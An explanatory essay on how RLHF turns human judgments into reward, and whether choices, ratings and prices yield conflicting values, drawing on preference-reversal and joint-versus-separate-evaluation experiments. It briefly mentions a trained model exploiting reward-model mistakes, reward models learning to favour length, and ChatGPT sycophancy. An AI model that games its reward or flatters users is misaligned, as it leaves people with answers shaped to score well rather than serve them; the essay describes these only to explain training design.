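# Whether the way people are asked changes the values an AI system learns

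## How human answers become a model's reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an AI model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a helpful explanation or a tactful refusal. People may choose the better of two answers, rate a single answer out of five, press a thumbs-up button or, in psychology laboratories, name a price. The elicitation method consists of the question, the form of the reply and whatever appears alongside them. In the usual mathematics, every such method measures the same hidden quantity, although psychologists have known since about 1970 that people sometimes choose one option but put a higher value on the other.

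Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to keep fresh basil from wilting. Answer A says in two sentences to trim the stems and stand them in a glass of water. Answer B gives the same advice, then adds four paragraphs about freezing, drying and choosing varieties. An annotator (a person who judges outputs for training) compares the two side by side and picks A, because the useful part of B is hard to find. A week earlier she had rated each answer on its own, giving A three out of five for helpfulness and B four, because B looked thorough. Her choice would teach a model to write shorter answers, while her ratings would teach it to write longer ones. She had a reason for each judgment, and it is not obvious which one the model should learn from.

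### From judgments to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence for training language models with human feedback. It starts with a model that has learned to predict text and has then been trained further on good responses written by people. Annotators then compare two or more model-generated responses to each of many prompts. One of the survey's examples, taken from a public dataset, is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's reply, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one.

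Developers train the reward model on these comparisons. They usually build it by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. Given a prompt and a response, the reward model returns a score, even for responses that no annotator has seen.

In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is only an approximation, so training on its scores without restraint can lead the language model to exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus τ times the drift, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from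 another.

### Fitting a reward to choices and to ratings

There are two common ways to turn human judgments into a score, and they need different data. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset paper from NVIDIA (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), calls them the Bradley-Terry style and the regression style.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, is for choices. It makes the probability that a person picks A over B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

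P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal rewards, the model gives each a probability of one half of being picked. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the gap that makes the annotators' actual choices most likely. If ten annotators compare the basil answers and seven pick A, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85 in A's favour. Training finds this gap by minimising a loss, the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice. The loss is 0.69 with no gap and 0.61 with a gap of 0.85. It rises to 0.73 with a gap of 2, which gives too low a probability to the three choices of B.

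The choices determine only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Rewards of 0.85 and 0 fit the ten choices as well as 100.85 and 100, so a Bradley-Terry score means nothing on its own. Winning also doesn't guarantee that an answer is good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two the annotator saw, and that both may be wrong.

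When annotators rate answers, the reward model is trained by regression to predict the rating itself, and the loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the annotator's rating. Suppose the same ten people rate each basil answer separately. Answer A gets two 2s, six 3s and two 4s, and answer B gets three 3s, six 4s and one 5. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, so r(A) = 3.0 and r(B) = 3.8. Predicting 3.5 for A, for example, would raise the average squared error from 0.4 to 0.65. The twenty ratings put B ahead by 0.8, although the same people's ten choices put A ahead by 0.85.

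### The assumption of a single reward

Both recipes assume that there is a reward, written r. In Liu and colleagues' setup, every prompt and response has an unobserved reward that measures the response's quality, and human feedback gives indirect evidence about it. This latent reward is a single hidden number for each option, which is supposed to underlie everything a person says about that option. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the Bradley-Terry model assumes such a number exists. It describes the fitted score as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

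If the latent reward exists, the fit to comparisons and the fit to ratings must rank answers in the same order. The function σ is increasing and equals one half at zero, so most people pick A exactly when r(A) is greater than r(B). The regression treats a rating as the reward plus an error that averages to zero, so A's average rating is also higher exactly when r(A) is greater than r(B). The size of the gap need not match, because one fit measures it in log-odds and the other in points out of five.

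Decision theorists call the underlying condition procedure invariance. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2006, a reprint of a 1990 paper) defines it as the requirement that equivalent methods of elicitation yield the same preference order. Someone who prefers A to B should then also ask a higher minimum price for A. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic pairs it with description invariance, which requires that equivalent wordings of the options make no difference. Without both, he writes, a person's preferences cannot be represented as maximising any utility. For the basil answers, this means that if the averages from those ten people held up in a much larger group, no r could satisfy both equations. A developer could still pool the choices and ratings and fit one reward to them all. The result would be a number somewhere in between, and the developer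 could not tell from that number alone that the choices and ratings conflicted.

Developers assume procedure invariance whenever they convert one kind of judgment into another. Lambert describes a common shortcut, used in the UltraFeedback dataset and others derived from it, in which developers label the highest-rated response to a prompt "chosen" and pair it with a lower-rated one labelled "rejected". If they converted the annotator's ratings this way, they would record that she chose B, when she actually chose A. Wang and colleagues tried a similar conversion in early experiments, and it produced comparatively poor Bradley-Terry models. They suspected that people who rate responses individually have different expectations from people who rank them, so they collected preferences separately.

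### Three sources of disagreement

A conflict between two methods does not by itself refute procedure invariance, because it could be due to chance. If annotators as a group were evenly split, seven or more out of ten would still pick A about 17% of the time. People may also answer the same question differently on different days. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for this, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret it as a model of a noisy labeler. Random error of this kind shrinks as judgments accumulate, provided it favors neither answer, so 700 choices of A out of 1,000 would not be luck. The single annotator in the basil example, who made one choice and gave two marks, provides very little evidence against procedure invariance.

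The response scale can also differ. A five-point scale allows ties, unlike a forced choice, and people may use it differently, with one person giving a three where another would give a four. If the same people score both answers, stretching or compressing the scale changes the gap between the scores but not their order. But if harsh raters happen to score answer A and lenient raters answer B, B can get the higher average even if everyone prefers A. A more serious possibility is that the response format changes what people pay attention to, so that they reward thoroughness when scoring helpfulness but directness when choosing between answers, a difference that more data will not remove.

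A person's judgment of an answer can also depend on whether she sees other answers beside it. In joint evaluation she judges options side by side, and in separate evaluation she judges each one alone. Four extra paragraphs on basil can look like diligence when judged alone, but like padding next to a two-sentence answer that is sufficient. Kaufmann and colleagues note that isolated judgments have no reference point, which makes it hard for people to stay consistent. Comparisons provide one, but each comparison carries little information.

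When a study compares side-by-side choices with ratings of single answers, both the scale and whether people see another answer change at once, so any difference in the results could come from either. The NVIDIA dataset is more useful here because its annotators saw both responses throughout. They rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose from a graded list that ran from "Response 1 is much better" to the reverse. Where their ratings and preferences disagree, the disagreement is unlikely to come from seeing each response in isolation.

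### From people's answers to the model's behaviour

Experiments can settle whether the way people are asked changes their answers. Whether that change survives into the trained model is a separate question about training, so evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

In the simplest case, training carries the change in reward over to the model in full. The policy that maximises reward minus the drift penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the starting model gives only the short answer and the long answer, each half the time. Although the same ten people supplied both datasets, the model gives the short answer 84% of the time after training on the reward from the choices, and the long answer 83% of the time after training on the reward from the ratings.

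Real training is more complicated, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. A reward model fits many thousands of judgments with one set of parameters instead of storing a separate number for every answer, so conflicts that point in different directions on different prompts may cancel. A large τ or other sources of reward would dilute what remains. A consistent bias is more worrying. If ratings favour length on most prompts, the reward model can learn to reward length in general, including on prompts that no annotator judged.

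### The feedback that developers use

The form of annotators' replies is one of many design decisions in RLHF, along with who the annotators are, what instructions they get and how to combine their judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that the designers of existing pipelines make these decisions in "strikingly different ways" and often give partial reasons or none. Companies also publish little of their human data. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on rankings and keep any ratings as supplementary information. Many annotators express degrees of preference, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers often reduce these to a plain win or loss before training.

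The details vary a lot even within one company, as two NVIDIA reports from the same month show. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pairwise human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a reward model that compares two responses, writes out its reasoning, and then gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). It was trained on data with both kinds of judgment. The ranking affects the reward only when the two scores tie. If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 2, the first ends up with 5.5 and the second with 2.5, a wider gap than many pairs with unequal scores will have. The basil annotator gave her two answers different marks, so a reward model that reproduced her marks and her choice would reward B, and her preference for A would have no effect.

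The comparisons used to score responses have also changed from one report to the next. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the reward model compares each response with its neighbours in a ring of sixteen. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares every pair. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares each response with one fixed response from another company's model. It also averages scores on separate criteria, whereas the earlier recipe used a single overall score. These are also changes in elicitation method, though a model trained on human answers now makes the judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the corresponding concern about the human answers, suggesting that annotators may form a preference on the spot when a task is ambiguous or value-laden.

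Ordinary users also supply feedback. In 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as one reward signal among several (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Each click is a two-point rating, usually of a single answer. The company also looked at side-by-side preferences, but to check candidate models before release. Much current training uses no human judgments of individual answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two alternatives to RLHF: rewards from automatic checks, which suit mathematics and code, and rewards from rubrics, where a model grades a response against explicit criteria.

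People are rarely asked to name prices when their answers are used to train a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues' survey lists many types of feedback, including critiques, comparisons, facial expressions and emergency stops, but not naming a sum of money. Pricing is mostly a laboratory method. Psychologists asked people which of two simple bets they would rather play, then the least they would accept to sell each one.

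## Experiments on choosing and pricing

Before running their experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, predicted that people's choices between bets would be inconsistent with the prices they put on them. In a study of gambling published in 1968, they had noticed that choices depended mostly on the probabilities, and prices mostly on the amounts of money. If that was right, they could construct a pair of bets that people would rank in opposite orders when choosing and when pricing. One bet would offer a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a low chance of a large one.

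*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested this with pairs of bets. For example, the safer bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost identical, $3.95 and $3.94, so neither bet is an obvious mistake.

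In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. They never played any of the bets. Across the six reported pairs, the students chose the safer bet 51% of the time but asked the higher price for it only 12% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

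The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safer bet, made up only 3.1% of all responses, compared with 42.5% for the predicted kind, and 144 students never showed it. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued from this imbalance that the reversals were not just carelessness, although economists later disputed how much of the pattern random error could produce. The students also marked the strength of each preference on a four-point scale. When they chose the safer bet, the average was about 3.1 whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice, so they had not been indifferent between the bets.

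In a second experiment, 66 students stated the most they would pay to play each bet in 49 pairs. Predicted reversals fell to 27.1% of responses and opposite ones rose to 12.7%. The researchers had expected predicted reversals to fall because people ask for more as sellers than they offer as buyers, and sellers in the first experiment had asked for an average of $3.56 more than the long shots' expected winnings. Buying prices are also weaker evidence against a single underlying value, because a buyer has already spent the price when she plays the bet, so some reversals are consistent with standard utility theory.

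The larger set of bets showed which features affected which answer. When the long shot carried a larger loss than the safer bet, more students chose the safer bet (a correlation of 0.82 across the pairs), but the size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. When the long shot's prize was many times the safer bet's, more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes had no relation to their choices (−0.03). This is hard to explain if a single hidden value determined both answers, since a feature that raised a bet's value should have made students both choose it more often and price it higher.

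In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to make people as careful as possible. Fourteen students took part individually and played the bets on a roulette wheel for winnings of between 80 cents and $8. They went through the choices three times and the prices three times, and on the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. They set prices using a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964, in which the participant names a minimum selling price and then receives a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she plays the bet. Her best policy is to name exactly what the bet is worth to her. If it is worth $3 and she names $4, she may miss an offer of $3.50, and if she names $2, she may have to sell for $2.50. Even so, six of the fourteen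 asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet, and another five did so some of the time.

The researchers then tried to talk people out of these inconsistent answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic released a partial transcript of an interview with a student who had chosen a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points three times in a row. (Each bet also carried a small loss.) He had priced the safer bet at 400 points every time, and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. These preferences left him open to what economists call a money pump. At his final prices, the experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and the experimenter could start again. Of the eleven students interviewed, six changed an answer after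 a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt. Another student said his assessment of the long shot had changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something."

Students playing for a few dollars might not take the task seriously, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. They reported the same reversals in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973). The reversals appeared even with bets that lose money on average, which the student experiments had not included.

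### Economists try to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted all of this. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003), a survey of the literature, describes their objections. Most of the earlier participants had nothing at stake, so they had little reason to think hard. The fourteen who gambled for real played for points and didn't know the exchange rate until the end. They also played every bet, so their expected winnings kept changing, and their attitude to risk might have changed too.

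Grether and Plott therefore paid one group a flat $7 and had another group play for real money. At the end, they paid the second group for only one decision, picked at random, so that no one got richer as the experiment went on. Prices contradicted 56% of the choices of the safer bet in the flat-fee group and 70% in the group playing for money. These results are good evidence that money doesn't eliminate reversals, but weak evidence that it makes them more common, because the percentages leave out everyone who chose the long shot.

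Another possible explanation was that the words "selling price" prompted people to bargain out of habit. Sellers ordinarily ask for more than they would accept, and people might do this even when the buyer is a random device. In a second experiment, Grether and Plott avoided the language of selling and asked people what exact amount of money would leave them indifferent between the money and the bet. Reversals were about as frequent as before. Grether and Plott concluded that the phenomenon was real and inconsistent with the usual theory of preference.

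Two follow-ups in 1982 had somewhat more success in reducing reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the stakes by 100 in play money and divided a real prize fund among the players in proportion to their winnings. Participants' prices then contradicted 45% of their choices of the safer bet, compared with 67% for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's study. In a second run, after participants had played one of their decisions for real, the rate fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant. Reilly put each person's $4 stake on the desk at the start, because earlier participants had told him the gains and losses didn't feel real. This seems to have reduced reversals, although he changed other things at the same time. Telling people the expected value of each bet also reduced reversals, but the rate stayed high. Collins and James (2015) credit a 1996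 experiment by Cox and Grether with bringing the rate down.

### Adding a sure amount of money

By the 1980s few researchers doubted that reversals happened, but it was unclear which assumption about preferences they violated. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the long shot higher. If her prices are accurate, she prefers the safer bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as a large sum, and values the safer bet the same as a smaller sum. Her preferences are then circular, or intransitive. Some theories allow for this. In regret theory, for example, people consider how they would feel if the option they passed up had won, and this can make their choices intransitive. If such a theory explains the reversals, her prices and choices could both reflect her preferences accurately, and the way of asking would not be the cause.

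Another problem was that the Becker procedure gives people a reason to name their true price only if they satisfy independence, the axiom that a preference between two lotteries does not depend on the parts they share. Because a random offer decides whether the seller plays the bet, naming a price creates a larger lottery that includes the bet. Someone who violates independence might do best by naming a price that differs from what the bet is worth to her.

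Tversky and colleagues dealt with both problems in their 1990 paper on the causes of preference reversal. To avoid relying on independence, they used an ordinal payoff scheme. They drew one pair of bets at random, and chance decided whether the participant played the bet she had chosen or the one she had priced higher. Only the order of her prices mattered, so pricing became another way of choosing between the same two bets.

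Each pair of bets also came with a sure amount of money, X. A group of 179 students worked through 18 of these triples, which covered a wide range of probabilities and prizes. They chose between the two bets, chose between each bet and X, and priced each bet. They chose the safer bet in 74% of cases but priced it higher in only 34%. The predicted reversal, choosing the safer bet but pricing the other one higher, made up 45% of responses, and the opposite reversal made up 4%. Real payoffs had no systematic effect.

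When the sure amount falls between the two prices, it can show where the inconsistency lies. Take a student who chooses a 28/36 chance of $10 over a 3/36 chance of $100, but prices the safer bet at $8 and the long shot at $12. Suppose the sure amount X is $9. Her prices imply that she would take the long shot over $9, and $9 over the safer bet. The experimenters can check both against her actual choices. If she makes both choices as her prices imply, the prices are fine and her three choices form a circle. If she takes $9 over the long shot, she priced the long shot too high at $12. If she takes the safer bet over $9, she priced the safer bet too low at $8.

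Tversky and colleagues found 620 reversals that they could diagnose in this way.

| Long shot or X? | Safer bet or X? | Diagnosis | Share of the 620 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | X | Intransitive choices | 10.0% |
| X | X | Overpricing of the long shot | 65.5% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | Underpricing of the safer bet | 6.1% |
| X | Safer bet | Both pricing errors | 18.4% |

Overpricing of the long shot, alone or combined with underpricing of the safer bet, accounts for 84% of the reversals. Only 10% fit a theory in which people have circular preferences and report them accurately. These shares are approximate, because a mistake in a single choice could put a reversal in the wrong category, but mistakes would have to be very common for circular preferences to explain most reversals. Most of the reversals are failures of procedure invariance, in which people value the long shot differently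 when they price it than when they choose between it and cash.

"Overpricing" here means only that the student's price for the long shot is too high compared with what she does when someone offers her $9. The design gives no reason to think that the choice is correct and the price is mistaken, so one could equally say that people undervalue long shots when choosing.

### Scale compatibility and contingent weighting

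Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested in 1971 that a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize and adjusts downward for the chance of not winning it. The adjustment is usually too small, because turning a probability into dollars takes effort. This hardly affects the price of a 99% chance of $4, which needs almost no adjustment, but people typically price a 33% chance of $16 too high because it needs a large one.

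Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, generalized this as scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Their reasons were that converting between units takes extra mental work, which can reduce an attribute's influence, and that the form of the answer may draw attention to whatever matches it. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize should count for more in pricing than in choosing.

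A contingent weighting model turns the idea into arithmetic. It lets the weight of an attribute depend on the elicitation method. For a bet with probability P of winning a prize V, the person ranks bets by

log P + α log V when choosing, and

log P + β log V when pricing.

With an exponent of 1, this ranks bets by expected value. A larger exponent gives more weight to the prize, so scale compatibility implies that β is greater than α.

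In base-10 logarithms, the student's safer bet has log P = −0.11 and log V = 1, and the long shot has log P = −1.08 and log V = 2. Moving from the safer bet to the long shot lowers log P by 0.97 and raises log V by 1. Since the exponent multiplies log V, the long shot scores higher only when the exponent is above about 0.97. Suppose her exponent is 0.8 in choice (α) and 1.2 in pricing (β). In choice the safer bet scores 0.69 and the long shot 0.52, so she takes the safer bet. In pricing the safer bet scores 1.09 and the long shot 1.32, so she asks more for the long shot.

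The same numbers also explain why overpricing affects mainly long shots. A sure sum has a probability of 1, so its score is the exponent times the logarithm of the sum, and each bet is worth the sure sum that has the same score. With the exponent for choice, the safer bet is worth $7.30 to her and the long shot $4.48. With the exponent for pricing, they are worth $8.11 and $12.61, so pricing raises the safer bet's value by 11% and almost triples the long shot's. If X is $9, she takes the cash over either bet but prices the long shot well above $9, which is the most common pattern in the table.

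Each pair of bets has its own flipping point, so a person's decisions across 18 pairs can be used to estimate each exponent. Tversky and colleagues estimated α from each participant's choices and β from the order of her prices. β was larger than α for 87% of participants. This shows that the model can describe the reversals, but not that matching units cause them. An experiment by Schkade and Johnson, described by Slovic and colleagues, provides some further evidence. A computer revealed only one part of a bet at a time and recorded how long people looked at it. People spent a larger share of their time on the prizes when pricing than when choosing. The difference was especially large when they reversed their preferences, and it disappeared when their answers were consistent.

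### Tests with other prizes and with delayed payments

If matching units are responsible, reversals should become rarer when the prizes aren't money. Slovic and colleagues gave 248 students three pairs of bets with money prizes and three with prizes such as film passes and holidays. In one of the non-money pairs, the safer bet offered a 92% chance of a paid weekend on the Oregon coast and the long shot an 8% chance of a paid week in Hawaii. The students chose the safer bet about as often with either type of prize, 63% of the time for money and 66% for other prizes. But they priced the safer bet higher 33% of the time when the prizes were money and 54% when they weren't. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

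That is a good test because the prices changed while the choices stayed almost the same, as the hypothesis requires. Reversals still occurred at a rate of 24%, however. Slovic and colleagues had not expected them to disappear, since people can still put a dollar value on a week in Hawaii, although with some difficulty. But with a rate that high, the reversals may also have other causes.

The hypothesis also implies that reversals can occur without risk. In another study, 169 students compared payments that were certain but delayed, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier, smaller payment 74% of the time. When they named the smallest immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each one, they priced the earlier payment higher only 25% of the time. In 52% of the responses, students made the predicted reversal, choosing the earlier payment but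 pricing the later one higher, and in 3% they did the opposite.

The students had compared the payments directly when choosing but judged them one at a time when pricing, which could also have caused the reversals. To check, the researchers repeated the study with 184 new students, who rated the attractiveness of each payment from 0 to 20, still one at a time, instead of pricing it. If judging the payments one at a time had caused the reversals, the ratings should have favored the later, larger payment, as the prices had. Instead, the ratings mostly agreed with the choices. The students chose the earlier payment 75% of the time and rated it higher 76% of the time, and only 11% of the responses were reversals between choice and rating.

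### The prominence effect

Scale compatibility does not explain everything. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of work from 1988, compared choosing with matching, in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. People gave more weight to the most important attribute when they chose than when they matched, which the paper called the prominence effect. One proposed reason is that people can easily choose by picking the option that is better on the attribute they care about most, whereas matching requires them to work out how much of one attribute makes up for a lack of another.

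Slovic and colleagues saw both effects in an experiment that compared several ways of ranking the same bets. Two hundred participants chose between pairs, priced each bet, and filled in either a missing probability or a missing prize. In one such question, the participant gives the chance of winning $125 that would be as attractive as a 33/36 chance of winning $50. If she answers 24/36 and the $125 bet offers only an 18/36 chance, her answer implies that she prefers the safer $50 bet. Participants favored the safer bet 76% of the time when choosing, 73% when filling in a probability, 49% when filling in a prize, and 37% when naming a price.

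Scale compatibility predicts the gap between 73% and 49%, since people put more weight on probability when they answer with a probability and more on money when they answer with money. It also predicts that choices, which have no units, should fall in between, but they matched the probability answers. Slovic and colleagues concluded that most people consider the chance of winning more important than the prize, and that prominence therefore pushes their choices toward the safer bet. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the data, and had previously seen no reason to think that probability mattered more than money. They did have support from other studies, in which probability dominated people's ratings of bets.

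Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared ratings and prices of gambles and found results that the contingent weighting model could not fit. They proposed instead that the elicitation method changes the rule people use to combine a gamble's probability and prize. Under certain conditions, people's ratings looked like the sum of the subjective probability and the subjective value of the prize, while their prices looked like the product. The subjective probabilities and values were the same in both tasks. On this view, people have stable judgments about the parts of an option but no single number for the whole.

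### Judgments that involve no money

Developers rarely ask annotators for prices, so the 45% rate for bets is not a reliable estimate of how often ratings of chatbot answers conflict with choices between them.

The mechanism behind the reversals does not depend on money. Slovic and colleagues asked 258 students to predict how ten other students would do in a history course, given each one's letter grade in one earlier course and class rank in another. Half predicted a grade and half predicted a rank. Where the two clues conflicted, those predicting grades favored the student with the better grade 58% of the time, compared with 42% for those predicting ranks. Although these predictions were about facts rather than preferences, the order still depended on the form of the answer. When people only picked which student would do better, without writing down a number, the difference shrank to 56%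 against 49%. Starting from a number and adjusting it too little therefore probably explains part of the effect, but can't explain all of it.

Other researchers have found similar results with more varied options. Chapman and Johnson (1995), in *Preference Reversals in Monetary and Life Expectancy Evaluations*, asked people to value health improvements, such as perfect eyesight, and commodities, such as a day's holiday in Bermuda. People preferred the health items when they answered in life expectancy and the commodities when they answered in money. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, found predictable reversals between cleaner air and better consumer goods, and attributed them to a combination of compatibility and prominence. *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* reports that the direction of a trade also matters, because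 people give an attribute more weight when they trade it away for another.

Scale compatibility makes no clear prediction about marks out of five for helpfulness, because no feature of a written answer obviously matches that scale. If annotators saw, say, an automatic accuracy score out of five beside each answer, scale compatibility would predict that they give that score more weight when marking than when choosing. No experiment described here tested this.

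Prominence applies more directly, since it needs only a choice and an attribute that people consider most important. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended it to options that differed on attributes such as price and quality. People were most likely to favor the option that was better on the more important attribute when they chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one, less likely when they rated them, and least likely when they matched them or gave them a monetary value. An annotator who cares most about directness might therefore choose the two-sentence answer about basil but rate the longer one higher.

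Ratings and choices can also differ in the other direction. Goldstein and Einhorn found in 1987 that people favor the safer of two bets even more strongly when rating than when choosing. Slovic and colleagues suggest that a scale from 0 to 100 resembles a probability and so draws attention to the odds. Therefore, although ratings and choices of delayed payments agreed, the two may not agree elsewhere. Those payments were also unusually easy to judge one at a time, because each was a sum of money and a number of years, and most people have some idea whether five years is a long wait.

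## Experiments on judging options together and one at a time

In the gambling experiments, people saw both bets when they chose but usually only one when they named a price, so the response scale and the chance to compare changed together. Goldstein and Einhorn distinguished these two changes in 1987. Other researchers have since kept the scale fixed and changed only whether people see a second option, and preferences still reverse.

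*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) traces research on such reversals to a 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White. Participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over money from a vacant lot between their houses. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people compared the two, 75% found the $600 settlement more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating.

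That study still changed the scale a little, because people picked a settlement in one condition and rated settlements in the other. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, removed this difference by having everyone answer with a salary. He asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY, for a salary of between $20,000 and $40,000. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the past two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one.

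Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 on average and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades. Most of the change was in the experienced candidate's salary, which was $6,400 lower without the other candidate for comparison.

Students in separate evaluation each saw only one candidate, so the reversal is between the averages of different groups, and no individual student was inconsistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers, by contrast, each contradicted themselves. This difference matters less for training data than it might seem, because a reward model is also fitted to judgments pooled from many people, who may each have seen different answers.

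### The evaluability hypothesis

Hsee's explanation is that attributes differ in what he called evaluability, or how easily people can judge them without a comparison. Students know that 4.9 out of 5 is an excellent grade average, but few could say whether 70 programs in an unfamiliar language is a lot. When Hsee asked students how clear an idea they had of each, on a scale from 1 to 4, their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience.

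Another of his experiments shows how the explanation works. In it, 116 students imagined being music majors with $10 to $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those shown the like-new dictionary would pay more than those shown the larger one.

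Suppose a student starts from a price of $20, adds $4 for a cover that is like new and takes off $4 for a torn one. If she sees only one dictionary, she can't tell whether its number of entries is good or bad, so the number doesn't affect her price. She would offer $24 for the smaller dictionary, which is like new, and $16 for the larger one, which has a torn cover. If she sees both, she learns that one has twice as many entries, so she adds $6 for the larger number and takes off $6 for the smaller. She would now offer $18 for the smaller dictionary and $22 for the larger. She cares about the cover as much as before, but she can now also judge the number of entries.

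The hypothesis predicts that the option that is better on the hard-to-evaluate attribute should do better in joint evaluation, and the option that is better on the easy one should do better alone. This gives the direction of a reversal, but does not mean that the order will always flip. If the student adds and subtracts only $3 for the entries, she offers $21 for the smaller dictionary and $19 for the larger when she sees both. She still offers more for the smaller one, but the difference has shrunk from $8 to $2.

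Hsee tested whether the gap between the two options differed between joint and separate evaluation, and in both experiments it differed by far more than chance would explain. The evidence that the order flipped is more mixed. When each student saw only one dictionary, chance alone would produce a lead as large as the like-new one's about one time in ten. The same was true of the experienced programmer's lead when students saw both candidates.

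### What people need to know to judge a value alone

Hsee and colleagues worked out how a person's judgment should change as the value of an attribute rises, depending on what she knows about the attribute. For example, two applicants to business school might score 590 and 610 on the admissions test. An evaluator who knows only that higher is better can't tell whether either score is good, so she should judge both applicants as roughly average. A graph of her evaluations against the scores would be flat.

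If she also knows the average score, she can tell good scores from bad ones but not how good or bad they are, so the line becomes a step at the average. If the average is 600, she rates the applicant with 610 well and the one with 590 poorly. If the average is 500, she rates both well and about equally.

If an evaluator knows the best and worst possible scores, her evaluation rises steadily between them, at a rate that depends on the range. A 20-point gap between two applicants is a fifth of a range from 550 to 650 but only a twentieth of a range from 400 to 800, so it should look larger in the narrower range. Real evaluations should follow this pattern less closely, because people guess at what they haven't been told.

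To test these predictions, the researchers asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college, from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score on an exam the researchers had made up. The students' average ratings were as follows.

| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
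| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

The ratings follow the three predicted shapes fairly closely. In the top row, no two scores received significantly different ratings. In the middle row, the only significant differences are between the ratings of scores on opposite sides of the average. In the bottom row, every score's rating differs from every other's.

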